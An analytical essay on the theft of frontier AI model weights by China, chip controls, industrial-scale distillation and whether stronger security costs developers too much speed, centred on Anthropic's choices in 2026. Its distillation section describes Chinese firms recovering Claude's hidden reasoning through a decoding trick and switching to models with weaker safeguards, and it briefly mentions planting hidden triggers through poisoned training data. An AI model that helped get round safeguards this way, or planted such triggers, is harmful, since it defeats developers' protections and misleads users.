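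The speed per chip is the assumption most likely to be wrong. Very large models run best on systems that closely link dozens of chips, and Chinese developers have trouble getting such systems. If each chip ran at a tenth of the assumed speed, the 5,000 copies would need 25,000 chips.

China could probably find either number of chips. Anthropic's paper mentions that US prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If each chip and its share of the server cost $50,000, those servers held 50,000 chips. The 5,000 copies would need a twentieth of the allegedly diverted chips, or half of them at the slower speed. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China also buys many advanced AI chips legally and gets round the controls by renting cloud computing power. A spy agency might hesitate to load stolen weights onto rented machines,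 but it could take over chips in China and leave the rented ones to Chinese companies.

Hacking takes very little computing power. In his April 2026 testimony, Lohn described a Chinese attacker who had linked about 20 AI models, each with its own task, to attack real victims. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports a test in which a Chinese model, GLM 5.3, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Working backwards from a published fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, and China needs no stolen model to do it. But even if a harder attack cost 100 times as much, a state could afford a great many, so the shortage of chips hardly lowers u for hacking.

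AI research is different, because researchers have to test their ideas. Most of an AI developer's computing power goes to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Suppose a new model makes every experiment twice as productive, and the American side can run ten times as many experiments. While only the Americans have the model, they learn 20 times as fast as their Chinese rivals. After a theft, they still learn ten times as fast. The theft removes the advantage from the model but not the one from chips, so u is well below 1.

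The chip reply is mostly right about a public service. China could not quickly offer a stolen model to hundreds of millions of people without taking chips away from the models those people use now.

### Why chip controls encourage theft

Anthropic had already told the White House that export controls make theft more tempting. Jason Matheny, who was RAND's president when it published its security levels, has made the same point. *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026) argues more broadly that China works so hard to acquire AI because it depends on others for what it needs, and that tighter controls deepen this dependence.

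Chip controls can therefore lower u while raising p, the chance of a successful theft. If tighter controls cut u from 0.6 to 0.5 but raised p from 0.5 to 0.6, p × u would still be 0.3, and the expected loss from theft would be the same share of the lead. The controls could still be worthwhile, because they also slow China's training of its own models and so lengthen the lead. But a government that tightens them without improving the security of the weights loses some of the benefit.

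Amodei put chips first again in July 2026. Moonshot had just released its Kimi K3 model, and the Trump administration was considering action against Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter against restrictions, but Anthropic did not. In a statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei denied wanting a ban on open-weight models. He proposed keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, cracking down on large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

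Amodei argued that China makes too few chips of its own and so "cannot build more powerful models than the US without US chips." He may well be right, but China could steal a model instead of building one. Amodei wrote that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and its Ministry of State Security. China could give a stolen model to the same users. The ministry would need few chips to use the model for hacking, but a great many to watch a whole population with it.

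He also quoted a warning by Vice President JD Vance that authoritarian regimes had "stolen and used AI", but none of his three measures would protect American weights from theft. Anthropic's May policy paper attributes the closeness of Chinese models to Chinese talent and two workarounds: access to American chips and access to American models through distillation. That explanation is consistent if Anthropic believes that nobody has stolen its weights so far. But the paper's plan for keeping a lead until 2028 leaves out weight theft, a danger the company had described to the White House in 2025.

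### What the weights leave out

Stolen weights come without the data, code and experience that went into training them. A thief can run the model but needs people who know how to train one to build its successor. Lohn listed weights, the algorithms or tacit knowledge for training, and chips as separate things China may want to steal. Tacit knowledge is what skilled people have learned from practice and never written down. Lohn's example was the machine that uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the most advanced chips. It is hard to build even from stolen designs, and keeping it running takes engineers with decades of experience.

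Lohn also explained why this barrier is weakening. Companies that give work to AI agents have to put what their employees know into files the agents can read, and spies can copy those files. An AI company that uses agents for its own research may be recording its methods in more detail than it did for human staff.

Chinese developers already have plenty of know-how. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the same base as K3 and improved it mainly through much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that K3 was 95 days behind the best closed models at its release, while K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. Moonshot gained a month on rivals that were also improving, without training a new model from scratch. A team with that skill could probably improve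 stolen weights in the same way.

New methods also spread without theft. Epoch AI gives the example of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which several other developers followed with similar models within months. But Epoch AI doubts that copying methods can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. Even a developer that learned every new method immediately would have to spend perhaps three months on a training run while its rivals moved on, a delay it could avoid by stealing the finished weights.

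Missing know-how would therefore delay a Chinese thief by some months, much less than it would delay a country without its own AI industry. American developers' secret methods may be further ahead than outsiders can see, which would make the delay longer. But a thief who can steal the weights may also be able to steal some of the methods.

### Whether China is running the same race

Stealing model weights would also gain China little if it doesn't want them. Lohn believes China mainly wants cheap models to be widely used, and he cited decisions that would be strange for a country desperate for the best AI. China uses its internet filters to block American AI services, which the American companies also refuse to provide there. Washington loosened its chip controls in late 2025, but in April 2026 the commerce secretary told the Senate that China had not yet bought any of the newly permitted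 chips. China's policy was apparently to support domestic chipmakers even if that caused shortages.

Chinese officials may also distrust an American model. Lohn mentioned research showing that adding just 250 documents to a model's training data can plant a hidden trigger in it. He also said that code leaked from Anthropic included a routine for poisoning models trained to copy its product. An agency with stolen weights would have to search them for such traps. The risk of missing one is a good reason to keep a stolen model out of a weapons system or a ministry's offices, but it matters less for hacking foreigners, where a failed attempt has few consequences.

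Even a country that wants cheap models can use an expensive one to train them. Someone who distills a model through customer accounts sees only the answers the company chooses to show and may lose the accounts at any time. With the weights, they could collect as many answers as their chips allow. They would also see the model's full reasoning and the probability it gives to every possible next token, which gives the model being trained much more information than the finished text.

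AI companies also hold information that a hacker could use without running a model. Lohn said they had a backlog of thousands of newly discovered software flaws. A spy who copied the list could start using it the same day, even with a shortage of chips.

Lohn testified before Moonshot released K3 and K3.1 Pro. A Chinese model so close to the best American ones suggests that at least one Chinese company is competing on capability as well as price. Epoch AI also saw signs of a stronger push towards AGI in China's latest five-year plan. If the two countries' aims are converging, the motive to steal is growing, and an executive planning for 2028 can't assume that China will be as uninterested as it was in 2025.

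### How long a stolen model stays valuable

A stolen model gives China an advantage only until Chinese developers can match it themselves. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models. Raschka measured the gap by finding the first closed model on public sale to score as high as K3.1 Pro on an index that combines many tests. That was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had reached that score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open model.

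Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag for open models at four months in the first part of 2026. Epoch AI also compared the two countries directly and found that Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

China is further behind in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open model on his measure, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put two slightly older Chinese models four to seven months behind, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, rated one of those two,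 GLM-5.2, significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

Barry published his figure before K3.1 Pro's weights came out, so the gap may have narrowed since. Testing the public version would not show the gap's current size. Maier reports that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights, so the company may still have a more dangerous version.

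All these figures compare models that outsiders can test. A thief would be more interested in the best model inside an American company, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The real gap depends on how long each side keeps its models to itself:

gap inside the companies = public gap + American holding time − Chinese holding time

If a Chinese model is released three months after a comparable American one, and the American company held its model back for three months while the Chinese company held its model back for one, the gap between their internal models is five months. Nobody outside China knows how long Chinese companies hold their models back. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China might well have very good private models and that it would be arrogant to assume otherwise. Anthropic also observes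 in its policy paper that Chinese developers seem to be keeping more of their best models closed.

But American companies probably hold their models longer before release than Chinese companies do. They have held back models because they feared misuse, and Anthropic was already using its stronger Model 2 internally in August. Chinese companies have won users by publishing strong models quickly. Now that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models, the gap between the two countries' public models may shrink while the gap between their internal models stays the same or grows.

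The public figures are also backward-looking, since they show how long ago American models were at the level Chinese models have reached today. How long a stolen model would stay ahead depends on how long China will take to reach today's American level, which scaling01 calls the forward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* On Raschka's index, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 and the Chinese model K3.1 Pro scored 337. The best closed models took 93 days to gain roughly those 31 points. Chinese developers would need another three months to gain them at the same pace, or six months at half the pace. A stolen private model would stay ahead for longer.

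A few months is often too short to matter for economic competition, because businesses take time to adopt a new model and could soon have a domestic one as good. But it is probably long enough to matter for military and intelligence work. Anthropic argued in its policy paper that a government could start using a new ability, such as finding software flaws, within weeks. It reported that Mythos Preview had helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A thief with the same model could have found many of those bugs first.

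A thief can also use a stolen model to find software flaws that remain useful after the model has lost its lead. A flaw can be exploited until the owners of the affected systems install a patch, which Lohn said can take a long time because some systems are hard to shut down and patches sometimes crash them.

The shelf-life reply also assumes a single theft. A spy inside a company, or an employee working for a foreign agency, might copy each new model as it appears. China would then stay roughly level in models while the access lasted, however quickly each copy became outdated.

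### Distillation on an industrial scale

Distillation gives Chinese developers another way to close the gap. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers of secretly distilling Claude and gave totals for five of them.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million |
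| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 |

Together these come to about 190 million exchanges, roughly 12 times the total in Anthropic's earlier accusation. The periods in the table differ too much for a fair ranking of the companies. The other two companies were SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic said SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. It said MiniMax had set up a disguised company to resell access to American models and probably collected the exchanges.

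According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. Moonshot sent back Claude's answers as if its own model had written them, and both companies saved exchanges for training. In ten days Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Both companies also found a way to recover Claude's hidden reasoning, which Anthropic normally replaces with a coded reference. They saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text.

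The same month, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) made similar accusations against six companies, five of which are also in Anthropic's report. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. Their details need some caution, because the models they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after that period.

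China's commerce ministry rejected the US government's accusations on 9 September as groundless and without legal basis. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called distillation a common and neutral technique, said that American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and threatened countermeasures. In Xinhua's account, the ministry did not deny that Chinese companies had distilled American models. It also did not address the fake accounts and stolen payment cards, which are the main difference between the conduct Anthropic alleges and ordinary distillation.

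### What distillation can and cannot copy

Distillation can copy a great deal. Epoch AI's best guess, which it based on evidence it called patchy, is that distillation can cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability severalfold. The savings are larger for a narrow skill than for broad ability. Anthropic found in its own research that a distilled model can pick up dangerous abilities even when the collected exchanges hardly mention them, because it learns general reasoning. The safeguards that make Claude refuse harmful requests don't carry over to the distilled model.

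Smaller distilled models perform worse. On a set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8 percent. A model with 32 billion parameters distilled from R1 scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. Distilled models may also do well on tests but worse at other work. A developer that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task probably still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning, which takes chips and skilled staff.

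Distillation also can't copy capabilities that the seller withholds. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not on general sale. Zhipu tried to distill hacking skills from Claude Fable 5, the filtered public version of Mythos 5, but gave up because the filters spoiled the results. Its employees switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

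Moonshot maintains that K3 improved mainly because of its own new architecture. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, argues that K3.1 Pro supports this, since Moonshot improved it after Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation. This is good evidence that Chinese models don't depend entirely on distillation, but weaker evidence that distillation did little, because Moonshot could have trained K3.1 Pro on exchanges it had collected earlier. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security website, argued that ending the distillation campaigns would slow Chinese progress without stopping it.

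Amodei's July statement is close to this. He wrote that distillation can bring China "within a few months of the US frontier" but can't make it equal. Stealing the weights can close the remaining gap, at least in models and for a while.

### A lead that leaks through sales

If American companies are already losing much of their lead through their own sales, does the security of their weights matter less? The retained-lead formula needs one more term. Let d be the share of the lead that distillation removes before any theft:

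retained lead = L × (1 − d) × (1 − p × u)

Suppose the lead would be 12 months without distillation or theft, distillation halves it, and p is 0.5 and u is 0.6, as in the earlier example. These figures are invented, and the formula treats the losses from distillation and theft as independent.

| | No theft of weights | Theft possible |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 12 months | 8.4 months |
| Distillation halves the lead | 6 months | 4.2 months |

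With both theft and distillation, the United States keeps a lead of 4.2 months on average. Perfect weight security would raise that to 6 months, and ending distillation would raise it to 8.4. On these figures, Amodei was right to give distillation priority for the models that companies sell. Theft shortens the lead by 3.6 months without distillation, but by only 1.8 months when distillation has already halved the lead, because there is less of it left to lose.

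The first row applies to a model that a company keeps to itself. Nobody outside the company can distill it, so theft shortens the US lead by the full 3.6 months. The loss is larger if China wants the model for hacking, where u is close to 1. These private models are also the ones most likely to give the United States a decisive advantage. The possibility of distillation therefore makes the theft of last year's public model less worrying, but not the theft of the best model.

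Distillation weakens the argument for speed more than theft does. With theft alone, at these values, each month that American developers gain by working faster adds 0.7 months to the retained lead. With distillation as well, it adds only 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 months, because when an American company rushes out a better model to stay ahead of China, Chinese developers can train their own models on its outputs.

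The companies can answer that sales fund the lead. In its policy paper, Anthropic counts American developers' revenue among their main advantages over Chinese developers, because it pays for chips and research. A company that stopped selling its best models would lose less to distillation, but it might have a shorter lead to protect. It is therefore reasonable to sell models even though some of their abilities will leak, but it is harder to justify releasing them sooner by arguing that America must stay ahead.

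Amodei's case for denying chips to China is stronger, because nobody can copy a chip through a customer account. Anthropic also argued that fewer chips would make distillation harder, since training the student model takes computing power too.

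## The reply that stronger security would cost too much speed

OpenAI and Anthropic can accept that theft would hurt and still object that preventing it would slow their work too much. Researchers on an isolated network can't download a new tool whenever they want one. Suppliers have to wait for vetting, and an engineer who has lost access to the weights must go through a colleague who still has it. Chinese developers keep working in the meantime, so the precautions might reduce a company's lead more than theft would have.

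Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argued more broadly that slowing AI down for safety helps China. Security is easier to defend than most precautions because it protects some of the lead over China, even though it also uses some of it up. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how many months of delay it causes and how many months of the lead it preserves.

### What high security costs

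Estimates of the cost are few and rough. RAND warned in 2024 that productivity would suffer markedly at SL4 and above. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, guessed in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that stopping a top-priority state operation would take about a third of an AI company's total budget. He said this was not a well-calibrated estimate. He also cited an early RAND report suggesting that some of the necessary research could take up to five years.

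Spending a third of the budget on security would delay a company by very roughly two months. This assumes that all the money comes out of spending on computing power, leaving the company with two-thirds as much, and that computing power and better methods together improve ninefold a year, as in the example in Anthropic's policy. The delay is then log 1.5 ÷ log 9 = 0.18 years, or about 2.2 months. It might be longer, because developers also use computing power to find better methods.

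The delay might also be much shorter, because the money for guards, buildings and security engineers doesn't have to come out of the chip budget. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $131 billion in cash on hand at Anthropic in October, a few weeks before the company sold shares to the public, though he also counted about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power.

Extra spending cannot easily make up for lost working time. In a May 2025 talk, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, gave no figures but identified the practices she thought would reduce productivity most (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). She said that dividing up information as strictly as secret government programmes do would have "prohibitive productivity costs". In her view, government clearances take too long, many of the companies' technical staff are not American citizens, and few engineers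 would agree to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. She also left open whether a company could serve customers at all from systems at SL5.

Thiergart wanted the industry to design cheaper substitutes for government practice, starting with much simpler systems that give an attacker fewer ways in. She did not conclude that SL5 was unaffordable. Preparing for SL5 also need not slow research much, because most researchers can work as usual until the company switches to the stricter rules. Concern about speed is therefore a reason to delay the switch but a poor reason to delay preparing for it.

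The companies themselves have disclosed little more about how much security slows their work. Anthropic has not published the productivity loss it measured in its isolated prototype, and OpenAI described the burden of its 2026 controls only in general terms. The most concrete figure comes from Anthropic's investor prospectus. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), the company postponed training a new base model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against weight theft. It warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth.

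Even a short delay can be expensive. In June, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, pointed out that a developer recoups much of a model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up (quoted in Willison, 2026). He was objecting to government limits on releases, but a delay for security has the same effect. If a model would have led the market for three months, releasing it six weeks late uses up half of that time.

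### When security pays for itself

The retained-lead formula gives a way to work out how much delay is too much. Suppose better security costs c months and lowers the chance of theft from p to q. The retained lead then goes from

L × (1 − p × u)

to

(L − c) × (1 − q × u)

Security pays when the second amount is larger, which happens when

c < L × u × (p − q) / (1 − q × u)

If the lead is nine months, a theft would erase 60 percent of it, and stronger security cuts the chance of theft from 50 to 20 percent, the limit is 9 × 0.6 × 0.3 ÷ 0.88, or about 1.8 months. The table shows the limit for other leads and values of u, with the same fall in the chance of theft. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real chances.

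| Lead without theft | Theft erases 20% of the lead | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.2 months | 0.6 months | 1.0 month |
| 6 months | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 9 months | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 12 months | 0.8 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The limit rises in proportion to the lead. If the lead is only three months, a company should give up no more than about 18 days for this much security. OpenAI's 2025 warning that the American lead was narrow and shrinking therefore supports the objection about speed. The objection is much weaker for someone who thinks America is a year ahead.

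For a public chatbot, u is low, so the delay from strict security may well outweigh the benefit. For a model that is good at hacking, u is close to 1, and the same measures can be worth a delay of months. A company could reasonably apply its most burdensome rules only to its most dangerous models and its unreleased ones.

How far the measures reduce the chance of theft matters just as much. If they cut it only from 50 to 40 percent, the longest delay worth accepting for a nine-month lead drops from 1.8 months to 0.7. Ladish's third of the budget would mean a delay of 2.2 months. That would be slightly too long if it cut the chance to 20 percent, but worthwhile if it ended theft altogether, because the limit would then be 2.7 months.

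Some security measures slow a company down for as long as they are in force. A company that works 10 percent slower, the figure in Aschenbrenner's example, loses 1.8 months of its lead over a year and a half. Strict rules are therefore harder to justify if a company adopts them long before it has a model worth stealing.

The formula measures only the average lead. In the earlier example, a developer that needed six clear months for safety work had an even chance of getting them from a nine-month lead. The extra security raises that chance to 80 percent if it delays the developer by no more than three months. So an executive who wants a lead to be careful should be willing to accept a longer delay for security than one who simply wants to be ahead.

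In the formula, L is America's lead over China, not Anthropic's. If Anthropic alone gave up six weeks, the American lead would shrink very little unless Anthropic had been well ahead of both OpenAI and Google. Anthropic would lose ground mainly to other American companies. This loss matters, and a company that thinks its rivals are careless may have public-spirited reasons to avoid it. But an executive who gives China as the reason for keeping up the pace needs to explain why losing ground to OpenAI should count as losing ground to China.

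### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had given up some speed for security by delaying pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose was to improve the new model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its makers intend) and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that training the next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time." *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he had no particular incident in mind.

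By announcing the six-week delay, Anthropic conceded that its protection was not good enough for the model it was about to train and that it had time to wait. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei might extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the company's progress by January.

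The delay may be the one Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reported that disclosure on 26 October, five weeks before the essay. If the delay is the same, Anthropic described it to investors as a business risk before presenting it to the public as an example for the industry.

For a lead of 6 to 12 months, the middle column of the table puts the longest worthwhile delay at 1.2 to 2.5 months. On those invented values, a six-week delay (about 1.4 months) would be worthwhile even if it shortened the lead by the full six weeks, unless the lead is near the bottom of Amodei's range.

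The actual loss is probably far smaller. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, estimated it with its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic postponed one training run but did not stop its other research, so most of its progress could continue.

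That estimate is disappointing for anyone who hoped the delay would give more time for safety work, but it also weakens the argument that stronger security slows developers too much. If protecting a training run shortens the lead by three days, then in the nine-month example, cutting the chance of theft from 50 percent to just under 49 would be enough to make up for that loss. The commercial setback could still be close to the full six weeks, because the finished model may come out that much later.

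A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay had set Anthropic back. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to use its chips for the later stages of training anyway. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR and other organisations access much like an employee's, and they may be able to check this. Investors did not seem alarmed: Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, although one day's share price is weak evidence about how much security slows a company down.

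Keeping researchers away from their best model could slow a company much more than starting a training run late. Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses each new advanced model for research on better models. Lifland estimated that such a wait, if Anthropic kept it up as AI progress accelerated, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Isolated networks and strict access rules might also keep researchers away from their best model, so the small effect of the November delay doesn't show how much SL4 or SL5 would slow a company.

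### China in the argument for slowing down

Amodei still uses China as his reason not to stop developing AI. He thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. But he also wants developers to slow down enough to make AI safely, and he offers two ways to reconcile these aims.

The first is for everyone to slow down together. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would admit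 outside evaluators on its own but do the rest only if the whole industry joined in. The six-week delay goes somewhat further than that.

The second is to slow China down too. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers the objection that China will catch up by saying that America has other ways to hold China back and that its advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Amodei backed three bills on chips and praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

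Amodei has a smaller lead to use for safety than he imagined when he spoke to Schneider in 2025. The six months he mentioned then were a quarter of a two-year lead. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of 6 to 12 months.

Lifland and his colleagues think this is nowhere near enough. In their view, making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead, so it probably requires an agreement with China. They would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate that agreement. If China refused, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing. That fallback needs strong security even more than Amodei's plan does, because a country that is barely ahead could lose its lead if its best model were stolen.

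### What the government provides

A company can also say that stopping foreign spies is the state's job, just as nobody expects an oil company to run its own air defences. Only a government can gather intelligence on the spies, prosecute them or threaten the country they work for with retaliation. The comparison fails because model weights sit on the company's own machines, and the government can't protect them unless the company changes how its staff work.

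Government protection has also failed. Ladish gave the example of the F-35 fighter, which America spent more than $50 billion designing. Chinese hackers broke into some of the less secure contractors and used that access to reach others. Hackers working for the Chinese state also stole 22 million records from the federal personnel office, including what people had disclosed to get security clearances. An AI company with many suppliers has the same weakness as the F-35 programme, and would still have it even if the intelligence agencies helped protect it.

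Most of the eight things Anthropic requested in March 2025 do need a government. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, recommended several of them. It called on the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department's AI centre to help leading developers defend themselves against hackers and insiders. It also proposed a centre for sharing information about threats to AI security, and technical standards for high-security data centres, chiefly for military and intelligence work. But these recommendations did not oblige any private developer to reach a particular level of security.

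Later measures have not filled that gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but it doesn't set a level of protection either. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence encourages companies to admit outside evaluators, according to Amodei. In December 2026 Rosen was still calling on the government to share classified threat assessments with the companies, which suggests they were not getting all the help Anthropic had asked for 21 months earlier.

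Anthropic has not always made this help its first request. When Chhabra (2025) testified for the company before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in December 2025, he mainly asked for tighter chip controls. He said that China meaningfully lagged behind America only in computing power. If that is true, weights are one of the few things worth stealing, since a finished model contains the results of computing power that China doesn't have.

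### Requiring security by law

A law that bound every American developer could remove much of the commercial disadvantage of stronger security, but the country would still lose time against China. If every developer lost c months, the American lead would shrink by c months, and the break-even calculation would apply to the country as a whole. A legal requirement is therefore easiest to justify when the lead is long and the measures prevent theft.

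Lawsuits are a poor substitute for regulation. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and someone harmed with a stolen model might be able to sue. But nobody could sue over the loss of America's lead over China. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that safety needs regulation in addition to liability, and the argument is especially strong for theft by a state.

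In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a law that would cover security. It would apply to developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. They would have to:

- protect weights, training systems and partners' access against both outsiders and insiders, with protection "scaled to the consequences of compromise";
- hire people to attack their defences regularly, and tell a government agency what kinds of weakness they found and whether they had fixed them;
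- report any theft of weights within 15 days of discovering it.

The proposal would make it harder for a company to keep an intrusion quiet, as OpenAI did in 2023. The required tests would also have to cover algorithmic secrets. But Anthropic named no security level, although four months earlier its own policy had recommended roughly SL4 for the whole industry. It proposed fines for skipping evaluations, failing to publish a safety framework or failing to report incidents, but none specifically for weak security. A company that honestly described poor defences might therefore escape punishment, unless an evaluator decided that the risk of theft made its models too dangerous.

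In his November essay, Amodei proposed giving the government more power, so that it could block the training or release of models above certain levels of ability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". According to Johnson, Amodei suggested that a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause was necessary. If security included protection against theft, a company could not train its next model until it could protect it. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would slow them directly but give them less reason to improve their security.

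The main danger is that such a law would demand the impossible. RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could reach SL5, so requiring it immediately would amount to a ban on advanced models. A detailed list of controls could also become outdated while companies continued to comply with it. Legislators could avoid both problems by requiring a level that companies can already reach, having government hackers test whether they meet it, and setting dates for the higher levels. Thiergart also suggested rewarding companies that reach a certain level, for example with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations. The public would then pay part of the cost of security that mostly benefits the public.

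### Asking for help at full speed

When only a government can do the security work, a company can fairly answer the charge of neglect by saying it has asked for help. But that doesn't excuse failing to cancel old permissions, or a setting that switches off the company's own records.

What a company should do while it waits for help is less clear. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. An executive who expects the government to move that slowly can't count on its help arriving before the models that need protecting. Every improvement also gives a thief a better model to steal. If an executive says that AI will decide the balance of power and that his company can't protect its models alone, he is choosing to risk their theft by continuing at full speed.

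Stopping until help arrives would be a poor choice for one company, because its American rivals could continue with security no better than its own. But a company has many options short of stopping. It can delay a particular training run, keep its strongest model on fewer machines, or hold back a data centre abroad until it has secured the site. These steps take some money and time, and none requires an act of Congress.

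Anthropic's November delay is such a step. OpenAI also slowed its work on Astra in 2026, but mostly to contain its own models, whereas Anthropic made the start of a training run depend partly on how well it could protect the weights. Amodei did not name a security level the company had to reach first. Unless he or the outside evaluators disclose one, nobody outside Anthropic will know in January whether it waited until the weights were safe enough or only until the six weeks were over.
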